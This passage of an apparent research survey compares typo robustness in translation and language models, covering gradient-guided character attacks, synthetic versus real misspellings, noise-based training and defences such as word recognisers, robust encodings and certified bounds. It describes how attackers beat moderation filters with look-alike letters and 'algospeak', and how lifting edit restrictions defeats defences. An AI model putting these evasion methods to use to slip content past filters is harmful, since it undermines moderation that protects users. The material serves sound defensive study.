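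The advantage of choosing edits over making them at random is clearer when the attacker has a specific goal. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to remove a particular word from a translation, the gradient-guided attack changed an average of 1.5 to 1.9 characters in its successful attempts, depending on the language, while random edits needed 5.3 to 7.7. In one case, changing the name "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" removed it from the translation. For a harder goal, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" ("competition") to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no typist would produce by accident and few readers could recognise.

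Ordinary users can still run into the failures an attacker would look for. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a 2017 case in which Facebook translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" because it confused the word with another that differed by one character. The mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest. A service that handles enough messages will receive some of the rare inputs that cause damaging errors, even though nobody is searching for them.

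### Attack typos and real misspellings on the same problems

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. They altered the problems with random punctuation, typos from Gan and colleagues' attack, and misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The attack typos came from an existing benchmark rather than from a new search against each model.

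| Version of the problems | Average accuracy, one answer per problem |
|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% |
| Punctuation noise, lowest level | 67.2% |
| Attack typos | 66.9% |
| Punctuation noise, highest level | 65.2% |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6% |

Alavi and colleagues found that real misspellings reduced accuracy by about 8 points and attack typos by 2. They don't report matching the number of edits, so the difference may not mean that human errors are more harmful than an attacker's. In their published examples, the attack altered two words of a question, while the Wikipedia misspellings altered about 20 of 52. Part of the question with Wikipedia misspellings reads "The eats three por breakfast every morning Rand bakes muffins por heir friends". In the original, Janet eats three of her ducks' eggs, but with "She" changed to "The", the model concluded that the ducks ate them.

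That example is a poor test of ordinary misspelling because about 40% of its words contain errors, and several of the replacements are different words. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the Wikipedia collection includes changes of meaning as well as misspellings. The 8-point loss therefore reflects how many words changed and how much meaning was lost, not only that people made the errors.

Alavi and colleagues also tried taking ten answers from the same model and using the most common one. This raised average accuracy to 78.9% on clean problems and 70.2% on those with Wikipedia misspellings, so the difference was still almost 9 points. Voting helps when a model's errors vary from one answer to the next, but not when a misspelling leads it to the same wrong reading every time.

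### Imitating a typist

Zhao and colleagues tried to make artificial typos more realistic. Their keyboard-based generator, MulTypo, also imitates where typists make mistakes:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.
2. It picks a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end, where earlier studies had found more errors.
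3. It replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps a character.
4. It halves the chance of picking that word again, and repeats the steps until it has made the required number of typos.

MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because changing them could change the right answer. This makes the test easier to interpret but the typos less realistic, since people do mistype numbers.

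Like the English raters, raters in 11 of 12 languages preferred MulTypo to a generator that ignores the keyboard. Arabic was the exception. The English raters still found about a third of MulTypo's sentences unnatural, which is not surprising since most of the sentences had 40 or 70 typos per 100 words. Raters did not compare these sentences with ones that people had mistyped, so the ratings show which generator is more realistic but not how close either comes to real typing.

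Zhao and colleagues also compared both generators with Wikipedia misspellings at equal rates. They tested one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in four languages. The table gives its scores on mathematics problems and translation. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Typos per 100 words | Ignoring the keyboard | Wikipedia misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
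| Mathematics | 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 10 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Translation | 40 | 30.2 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| Translation | 70 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

On mathematics, Wikipedia misspellings did less damage than random characters at every rate, which supports the view that the large loss in Alavi and colleagues' test came partly from the number of errors. MulTypo and Wikipedia misspellings gave almost the same score at 10 typos per 100 words, but MulTypo did far less damage at 70. MulTypo may therefore be a reasonable substitute for real misspellings at low rates but too mild at high ones. Its smaller effect on mathematics could also come partly from leaving numbers unchanged, if the other methods changed them. On translation, Wikipedia misspellings did the most damage of the three, so the ranking depends on the task.

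In another comparison that Sperduti and Moreo describe, Ravichander and colleagues had people retype questions without correcting their mistakes. These typos did slightly less damage on average than artificial ones. When people read questions aloud and software transcribed them, the errors did more damage than those from retyping, which shows that the way people enter text matters too. MulTypo imitates only physical keyboards, so it doesn't cover phones, where autocorrect can replace a misspelling with the wrong word, or Chinese, where people usually type a word's pronunciation and then choose among characters.

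### Second-language style and typos together

People writing in a second language may also make typos, but most studies test one kind of variation at a time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested four versions of each prompt: the original, one in the style of English as a second language (ESL), one with typos from MulTypo, and one with both. A program made the ESL changes using rules such as omitting articles, changing word order and simplifying sentences. The rules imitate beginners with eight first languages, including Arabic, Mandarin and Spanish.

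Let $\Delta$ be the number of points a model loses relative to the original prompts. Liu and colleagues compared the separate losses with the combined loss:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{combined}}$$

If a model loses 4 points from the style, 6 from typos and 8 from both, then $\delta = 2$, because the combined loss is 2 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses. A negative $\delta$ would mean that each kind of variation makes the other more harmful.

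The four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, generally performed worse with a change in style and typos together than with either alone. On questions with fixed answers, the combined loss was usually close to the sum of the two separate losses or smaller. It can be smaller because a typo can't make a model miss a question that it already gets wrong because of the style. On open-ended tasks such as conversation, the results varied more between models and scoring methods. A developer therefore can't reliably predict the combined loss by testing each change separately.

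Liu and colleagues stress that their prompts do not represent real second-language writing. Their rules make the same kinds of change to every prompt, whereas a learner may avoid a difficult construction, use a word from another language or write a shorter question. The study is good evidence that researchers need to test different kinds of variation together, but it doesn't show how well these models serve people who write English as a second language.

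### Real attackers need not be subtle

Most published attacks start from an existing text and try to change it as little as possible. Real attackers often have no such text. A spammer can write a new advertisement that only has to tell the recipient what to buy and where. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defences studied artificial games with little connection to a specific security problem. Their list of more plausible attackers includes people who can send anything that delivers their content.

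Such attackers can also make changes that everyone notices. Sperduti and Moreo describe users who replace letters with look-alikes to get an insult past a moderation filter. The target has to recognise the insult, but the spelling can look strange. Others avoid a filter by inventing words, a practice known as "algospeak". No limit on edit distance or sentence similarity describes this practice, because the writers only need their readers to understand the new word.

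So worst-case accuracy under small edits can overstate security. If an attacker can use every edit in $P(x)$ and many other texts, the model's accuracy against that attacker can only be the same or lower. But many published attacks assume hundreds of queries and access to confidence scores, which a spammer may not have. Spam filters also check links, usernames and account behaviour, so fooling the text classifier may not be enough. An attack success rate could therefore underestimate or overestimate the real risk.

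Subtlety matters to some attackers, such as those who must get text past a human moderator. Small edits also help researchers find a model's errors, because the right answer is less likely to have changed. These purposes call for different tests. A test of a spam filter should let the attacker write freely and check whether recipients still understand the message. A test of whether a model treats two equivalent sentences alike needs strict checks on meaning, but the edits needn't be ones a criminal would make.

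The same distinction applies to benchmarks. Look-alike letters and invisible characters matter for a moderation filter, but few people use them when asking for help with homework. A score that averages them with ordinary typos is a poor measure of how a model handles either attackers' text or ordinary users' text. Separate scores would be more useful, especially if the ordinary errors matched the rates and combinations found in what the service's users write.

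## Does training on artificial typos help with real ones?

Developers can easily add artificial typos to any amount of training text, whereas real misspellings take time to collect and vary with who is writing. The results of two machine translation studies seem to conflict on whether training on artificial typos helps a model cope with real ones. Belinkov and Bisk found almost no benefit, but Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, recovered up to half of the quality lost to real misspellings. Both teams translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English and used much the same collections of human errors. They measured quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation.

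### Scrambled words and wrong keys

Belinkov and Bisk's main model builds its representation of each word from short runs of letters, so it can still use part of a misspelled word. They made several noisy copies of the training text. In one, they swapped two neighbouring letters in each word. In others, they shuffled the inner letters, shuffled all the letters, or replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. For natural noise, they replaced words with recorded human errors wherever their list had one.

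They then trained a separate model on each copy and tested it on every kind of noise. The table gives some of the BLEU scores for French. "Scrambled" means that all the letters of each word were in random order.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
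| Scrambled and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model handled the kind of noise it had trained on but not much else. Training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1. Training on both kinds of artificial noise raised the score on human errors by only 1.3 points in French and from 14.0 to 15.6 in German. In Czech, it lowered the score from 10.2 to 8.7.

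The model's weights suggest why. It reads words through filters that each cover six letters. After training on scrambled words, the weights within each filter were nearly equal, so the model was close to adding up the letters of a word regardless of their order. This helps it recognise "iones" as "noise", but doesn't help with "noide", where one letter is wrong. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that always averages the letters of a word, so their order has no effect. It scored 34.3 on French text whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 4.3 on keyboard typos and 12.6 on human errors.

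Training on human errors worked far better, raising the score on such errors to 36.0, but it lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8. A likely reason is that the program replaced every word for which it had a misspelling. This affected about 40% of the words in the French training text, so the model rarely saw their correct spellings. The drop was smaller when each training sentence had either keyboard typos or human errors, chosen at random. That model scored 38.5 on clean text and 34.7 on human errors. Adding scrambled sentences to the mix gave the best average across all the tests.

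The score of 36.0 probably overstates how well the model would handle unfamiliar misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same list. The German list covers only 1,344 words, averaging 2.5 misspellings each, which is few enough for a model to memorise. Belinkov and Bisk found that the share of test words missing from the training text was about the same for human errors as for clean text, so the model had already seen most of the misspellings in the test.

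A spell checker didn't solve the problem either. Belinkov and Bisk also found that Google's spell checker raised Google Translate's score on misspelled German from 18.6 to 25.0. The clean version scored 38.7, so correction recovered only about a third of the loss.

### A milder mixture with missing letters

Karpukhin and colleagues added artificial typos to 40% of the training words. They deleted a random letter from 10% of words, inserted one into another 10%, replaced one in another 10%, and swapped two neighbouring letters in the remaining 10%. The typos changed on every pass through the training data, so the model saw different misspellings of the same sentence. They used human errors only in the test.

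The table gives BLEU scores with clean training and with artificial typos in training. The percentages show how many test words had human errors.

| Language | No errors | Few errors | More errors | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 32.7 → 33.0 (2.4%) | 27.9 → 31.3 (9.7%) | 12.5 → 23.3 (39.4%) |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 37.3 → 38.5 (3.3%) | 30.5 → 34.1 (13.5%) | 11.5 → 19.4 (53.7%) |
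| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 26.6 → 26.5 (1.6%) | 24.3 → 24.9 (6.1%) | 16.6 → 18.9 (24.5%) |

At the highest error rate, human errors lowered the German model's score by 21.7 points, and training on artificial typos recovered 10.9 of them, or half. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. The training never lowered scores on clean text by more than 0.7 points.

However, the large gains come on text in which a quarter to a half of the words are misspelled. At the lowest error rates, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.2. In German, training on typos lowered the score by 0.7 points on clean text and raised it by 0.2 when 2.4% of words had errors. If the effect changes steadily between those rates, the training starts to help when just under 2% of words are misspelled. This estimate is rough because differences this small may be due to chance.

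Karpukhin and colleagues also tested which typos caused the gain. They trained German models on one kind of typo at a time, at a rate of 10%, and then on the full mixture with one kind left out. They tested all these models at the maximum rate of human errors.

| Kind of typo | Gain when used alone | Loss when left out of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a letter | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Inserting a letter | 2.5 | 4.5 |
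| Replacing a letter | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Swapping two letters | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Training on deletions helped by far the most. Training on replacements was slightly harmful alone but useful in the mixture, so testing each kind of typo separately wouldn't have predicted the best combination.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies are most comparable on German. After training on clean text, Belinkov and Bisk's model scored 34.8 on clean text and 14.0 when about 40% of the words had human errors. Karpukhin and colleagues' model scored 34.2 and 12.5. But training on artificial typos raised the score on human errors by at most 1.6 points in Belinkov and Bisk's study and at most 10.9 in Karpukhin and colleagues'.

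The kind of typo used in training probably explains much of this difference. Belinkov and Bisk rearranged or replaced letters but never deleted or inserted any. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of their mixture, their German model scored 15.0, only 2.5 points above the model trained on clean text. They suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the model to tolerate letters in unexpected places. A simpler explanation is that people often leave letters out. Missing letters made up about a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, so a model trained on deletions is partly training on the kind of error it will be tested on. If this is the main reason, artificial typos should help much less with errors based on sound, such as "Tud" for "Tut", but neither team reported separate scores for different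 kinds of human error.

The amount of noise also differed. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise altered nearly every word that was long enough to alter, so their models rarely saw a misspelled word among correctly spelled ones. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact, which let the model learn to infer a misspelled word from its context.

Another difference is that Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy for each kind of noise, so their model saw the same misspellings on every pass and could memorise them. Memorising is less useful when the typos change on each pass. Both teams' models built words from letters, but Belinkov and Bisk then processed the sequence of words with an LSTM, while Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

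No single experiment isolates these four factors. The test that left out one kind of typo at a time comes closest, but it varied only that factor, and only within Karpukhin and colleagues' set-up. To separate the factors, someone would have to start from Belinkov and Bisk's set-up and change the kind of typo, the amount of noise, the redrawing and the model one at a time.

The "natural" tests in both studies use human errors, but a program inserted them into clean talks one word at a time, so neither study tested text as people write it. When a word had several recorded misspellings, the program chose among them with equal probability, so a rare misspelling appeared as often as a common one.

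### Reddit comments as people wrote them

Karpukhin and colleagues ran one test on unaltered text, using Reddit comments, and the benefit disappeared. Training with artificial typos changed the translation score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English.

The comments came from *MTNT*, a collection that Michel and Neubig (2018) built for this purpose. To find comments that differed from standard training text, they kept English and French ones only if they contained an unfamiliar word and at least one line to which a language model assigned a very low probability. Professional translators then translated them. A spelling and grammar checker found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in the English test comments, compared with 0.2 in a standard set of news articles. The French rate was 4.6, but the checker seemed to count names as errors in French and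 also found 2.8 per 100 words in French news.

Even Reddit comments selected for being unusual therefore have far fewer misspellings than the most heavily altered TED talks. At error rates of 2 to 5%, Karpukhin and colleagues' results on the talks suggest a gain of about a point at most. The lack of a clear gain on Reddit fits that prediction and doesn't contradict the large gains at high error rates.

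The comments are difficult mostly for reasons other than misspelling. Michel and Neubig list spoken forms ("wanna"), abbreviations ("tbh"), dialects, emojis, Reddit jargon ("upvote") and words from other languages ("This is so kawaii"). French users shorten "catholique" to "catho", which removes five letters at once. A program that deletes one random letter will never produce "catho", and a model needs to learn it as a word.

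Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. They inserted spelling errors, extra common words, swear words and emoticons into 100,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, at rates based on the Reddit collection. After further training on these sentences, their French-to-English model's score on Reddit comments fell from 14.4 to 13.5. They added the noise to the English translations as well as the French originals, so the model may also have learned to write errors, which would explain part of the fall.

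Another of their methods raised the score to 20.5. They translated the French sentences into English and back, using models trained on TED talks and Reddit comments and a tag that selected the Reddit style. The resulting French was informal as well as imperfect. But the models had learned this style from real Reddit comments and their translations, so the gain is not evidence that rule-generated typos are enough.

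Real examples helped most. Training directly on about 19,000 Reddit comments and their translations raised the score to 23.7. Training first on the sentences with inserted noise and then on the Reddit comments raised it to 25.1. When Vaibhav and colleagues used clean TED talks for the first step instead, the score was 24.1. The inserted noise raised the score about one point more than extra clean text did, and only when real examples followed.

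### Larger models without typo training

By 2024, large models had become much more robust to typos without special training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared small translation models for single language pairs with three larger systems: NLLB (which covers 202 languages), TowerInstruct (a language model adapted for translation), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They scored translations with COMET, which rates how well a translation matches the source and a human translation. On clean English-to-French text, all four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8.

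They then swapped two neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words. From the trend, they estimated that swaps in every word would lower the small model's score by 71 points, NLLB's by 22, TowerInstruct's by 19 and GPT-3.5's by only 4. Neither NLLB nor TowerInstruct used techniques specifically meant to improve robustness. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did much better than M2M, another multilingual model of nearly the same size.

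Peters and Martins also used social media posts that people had corrected by hand, so they could measure the effect of real errors in their original context. They had each model translate both the original and corrected versions of each post. From English to German, the original spelling lowered estimated translation quality by 6.5 points for the small model, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for TowerInstruct and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The models ranked in the same order on artificial swaps from English to French.

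Models that resist artificial typos tend to resist real ones too. This doesn't show that training on artificial typos produces both kinds of resistance, since the models also differ in their data, size and design. A plausible explanation is that large collections of web text already contain many real misspellings, with enough context for models to learn what they mean. Peters and Martins consider it an open question whether training on artificial noise helps with real errors.

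Spelling correction can now do more harm than good, because when text has few errors, the corrector's own mistakes can outweigh its useful corrections. Peters and Martins ran English Reddit comments through two correctors before translating the comments into French, and both correctors lowered every model's score by at least one point. With the larger corrector, 29% of TowerInstruct's translations improved and 35% got worse.

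### Fine-tuning on noisy prompts

More recent studies have applied the same idea to language models that follow instructions. They add noise during fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. None of the three studies below tests its models on errors that people made.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained Qwen and Llama models on about 123,000 instructions, varying the share they altered from none to all. The six types of alteration included misspelling words and deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting them, so the results are only weak evidence about typos in particular. The benefits were mostly small. When every prompt in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was altered, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.9% after clean training and 69.2% after training with every instruction altered.

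The difference looked larger on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With every test prompt altered, the same model scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% when half the training instructions contained noise. But it had scored 54.9% before any of this training. The noisy instructions seem to have prevented a loss that clean training caused, without making the model more robust than it was at the start.

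In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small programming models either on clean task descriptions or on descriptions with typos, synonyms or rephrased sentences. The table gives the average share of problems solved. The relative loss is the drop on altered descriptions divided by the score on clean ones, averaged over the models.

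| Model | Clean descriptions | Altered descriptions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| After fine-tuning on altered text | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on clean text. Training on altered text then raised the score on altered descriptions by only 0.5 points and lowered the score on clean ones by 1.0. The relative loss fell from 12.8% to 8.2% mainly because the models got worse on clean text.

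Liu and colleagues reported detailed results across kinds of noise only for a model with 1 billion parameters, and relative loss is even more misleading for that model. After training on random typos, its relative loss on random typos fell from 17.8% to 9.2%, but it solved fewer of the problems with typos, 16.8% compared with 17.5% after clean training. The relative loss fell only because the model's score on clean descriptions dropped from 21.3% to 18.5%.

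Results for the same model give some evidence about noise it hadn't trained on. Training on a mixture of character changes raised its score on descriptions with such changes from 14.3% to 15.6%. But it lowered the score on descriptions with changed words from 18.4% to 15.2%, and on rephrased ones from 18.9% to 16.6%. Training on all kinds of change avoided these losses, but then the test contained no kind that was new to the model. The test used only 161 problems and one small model, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

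Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, reported larger gains with a method called CoIPO. It trains the model to make its predictions for a noisy prompt more like those for the clean version and less like those for a prompt from a different task. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CoIPO raised accuracy on prompts with typos from 72.1% to 83.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts reached 78.0%.

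Accuracy on clean prompts rose almost as much, from 75.3% to 83.9%, so most of the gain is general improvement at the tasks. The training data included at least one of the test tasks, and the training and test prompts contained the same four kinds of noise: typos, word substitutions, random strings and irrelevant sentences. Yang and colleagues didn't report a model fine-tuned only on clean prompts, so their results can't show how much of CoIPO's gain came from the noise. That comparison matters because clean fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' study.

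Testing such models on real typos would be fairly simple, because some collections pair mistyped text with corrections. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024), for example, describes a test of search models trained on generated typos, using 60 real queries with typos and a corrected version of each. Each query is 1.7% of that set, so detecting a gain as small as the half point Liu and colleagues found would take a much larger set.

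## Does a defence against one attack hold against another?

Besides adding noise to the training data, developers can clean up the text before the model reads it, train the model on attacks, or prove that no edit from a fixed list can change its answer. These defences mostly protect against the edits their designers had in mind, and some fail almost completely when an attacker makes a slightly different kind of edit.

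### Recognising words before classifying them

Pruthi and colleagues placed a small network in front of the classifier to work out which word each misspelling stands for. For every word in the sentence, this network receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. It learned to restore the original words in film reviews with random misspellings, using the rest of the sentence as context.

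The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for everything else. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing such words on as typed, sending them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing them with "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Replacing them with "a" worked best, raising BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0% under one chosen edit per review and from 24.6% to 68.0% under two. Swapping letters no longer had any effect. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%.

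Better word recognition didn't always make the classifier more robust. On heavily misspelled reviews, the version with a second recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaces unknown words with "a". But BERT's accuracy under attack was slightly lower with the second recogniser, at 73.0%. Passing unknown words on as typed also led to fewer wrong words than using "a", at 10.2%, but accuracy was only 68.0%.

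Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. Suppose there are 100 possible misspellings of "beautiful". One recogniser corrects 95 of them and turns the other five into five different words. Another corrects only 90 but turns the other ten into "a". The second makes twice as many errors, but it gives the attacker only one wrong word to try instead of five.

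They call this quantity sensitivity. Let $W$ be the recogniser and $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ the misspelled versions of a sentence $s$:

$$S_W = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs among } W(s'_1), \dots, W(s'_n)}{n}\right]$$

Two of the recogniser's outputs count as distinct only if they give the classifier different inputs. In the example, the sensitivities are 6% and 2%. For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, Pruthi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on unchanged, 14.7% when it sent them to a second recogniser, and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". A good defence needs both few errors and low sensitivity.

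Replacing words with "a" can also damage correct text. On a task where BERT judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names.

### One code for a word and its typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word and its likely typos with a shared code. The classifier receives only these codes, which leaves few enough possible inputs for a program to check them all.

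Some typos could come from more than one word. "Aet" could be "at" with an extra letter or "abet" with a missing one, and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". If words that share a typo always get the same code, no typo can change a word's code. But "at" and "about" then get the same code, because each shares a typo with "abet", and the classifier can no longer tell these two common words apart.

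Jones and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise. Their program starts with each of 100,000 common words in its own group and merges groups step by step. It favours merges that reduce the number of codes a word's typos can lead to, and avoids putting several frequent words in the same group. A typo that could come from words in different groups gets the code of the most frequent of those words. Each group's code is its most common word, so BERT can learn from the coded text in the usual way.

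The attacker may make one edit in each word but must keep its first and last letters, so even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. However, for 66% of the film-review sentences tested, every permitted version produces the same coded text. For nearly all the others, the program can list the possible coded texts and run the classifier on each one. This gives the exact worst-case accuracy.

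Jones and colleagues' defence had a worst-case accuracy of 71.3%, averaged over six tasks. A search for damaging edits reduced unprotected BERT to 6.6% and BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser to 35.3%, and their true worst-case accuracies may be lower. On film reviews, the recogniser kept accuracy at 53.2%, well below the 75.0% in Pruthi and colleagues' own test. Jones and colleagues trained their own version of the recogniser, but much of the difference is probably because their attacker could edit every word.

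Obtaining the guarantee lowered average accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The loss was largest on natural language inference, where MNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, a smaller inference test, worst-case accuracy was 49.8%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the same answer on RTE would score about 50%, and no attack could lower that score. A guarantee of robustness is therefore useful only if the model is also accurate.

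### Lifting one restriction

Both defences assume that the attacker follows the restrictions meant to keep each word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted these restrictions one at a time and ran Charmer, their character attack, on film-review sentences. The table gives Charmer's success rates.

| What the attacker may do | Against word recognition | Against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
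| Keep to all the restrictions | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Also edit the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also edit words of fewer than four characters | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| Also edit last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also edit first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| Ignore all the restrictions | 100% | 100% |

The 98.09% result is consistent with Jones and colleagues' guarantee, because the attacker used edits that the guarantee doesn't cover. It does show that the encodings give little protection against those edits. A defender who knew only the first row would think the model almost impossible to attack, but an attacker needs only a space or a punctuation mark.

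Spaces do so much damage because both defences treat anything between two spaces as a word. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser turned it into "cold running". The robust encodings changed "asto nding" to "also nothing". The recogniser made the model easier to fool when Charmer ignored the restrictions. The attack then needed 1.28 edits on average, compared with 1.47 against BERT alone.

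An attacker with no restrictions can also change the meaning of the text. In one attack on an unprotected model, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched", so the model's new answer may have been correct. The rule against editing short words prevents this edit. But lifting that rule alone made little or no difference to either defence, so edits like this can't explain the large increases in the table. People also make such edits in ordinary typing, when they leave stray spaces or mistype first letters.

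### Training on one kind of attack

Adversarial training doesn't require a separate program to recognise or encode words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film-review sentences, using either Charmer or the word-substitution attack TextGrad to perturb the inputs. They then tested the models against TextFooler and against Charmer limited to a single edit. The accuracies after attack can be calculated from the success rates and the accuracy on clean text.

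| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer's success rate (accuracy after) | TextFooler's success rate (accuracy after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% (33%) | 95.2% (4%) |
| On character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% (69%) | 95.2% (4%) |
| On word substitutions | 80.9% | 67.3% (26%) | 71.4% (23%) |

Training on character edits made the model much more robust to them but had no effect on the success rate of TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. Training on word substitutions made TextFooler less successful, although it still flipped most answers, and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by more than 11 percentage points. After the same training, the success rate of Charmer, a character-edit attack, was 3.32 points higher, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe as harm to character-level robustness. But the rate varied by 4.87 points across five training runs, so the rise may be due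 to chance, and it is safer to conclude that training on word substitutions gave no protection against character edits.

The 20.3% may be optimistic even for character attacks, because the model faced the same attack in training and testing. Pruthi and colleagues had much less success with adversarial training. It raised BERT's accuracy under one chosen edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and accuracy under two edits fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. They found that the model learned to handle the attacks in its training data but not attacks on new words. The two studies used different training methods, so how well adversarial training works may depend on the method.

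Some protection carried over in a third study. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, added DeepWordBug's misspellings to the training data of DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%. Accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose by 3 to 6 points, but still reached no more than 34.7%.

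### Guarantees for a list of synonyms

Adversarial training can only use the attacks that a search finds. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead calculated limits on how much any combination of listed synonyms could change the model's answer. Giving each group of synonyms one code, as Jones and colleagues do with typos, would not have worked. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

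Interval bound propagation keeps the words separate and tracks the lowest and highest value each number inside the model could take. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers and the text is "best film". The attacker may replace "best" with "better" or "finest", and "film" with "movie".

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| best | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| better | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| finest | 1.8 | 0.9 |
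| film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Any word that replaces "best" has a first number between 1.2 and 2.0 and a second between 0.4 and 0.9. For "film" or "movie", both numbers lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If the model adds up the words' numbers, the first total is between 1.3 and 2.3, and the second is between 0.5 and 1.2.

The model next computes a score, which is twice the first total, minus the second total, minus 1. It labels the text positive if the score is above zero. The score is lowest when the first total is as low as possible and the second as high as possible:

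$$2 \times 1.3 - 1.2 - 1 = 0.4$$

Since 0.4 is above zero, no combination of listed words can make the label negative. A deeper network repeats this calculation at every layer, using the limits from one layer to find those for the next. For a layer that computes $z = \sum_j a_j x_j + b$, where each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lower limit is

$$z_{\text{low}} = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j l_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j + b$$

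The upper limit swaps $l_j$ and $u_j$.

These limits can be too wide. The lowest score of any real combination is 0.9, for "better film", but the calculation gave 0.4 because it combined the low first number of "better" with the high second number of "finest", and no listed word has both. If the model subtracted 1.5 instead of 1, the lower limit would be −0.1 and there would be no guarantee, although all six versions of the text would still score above zero.

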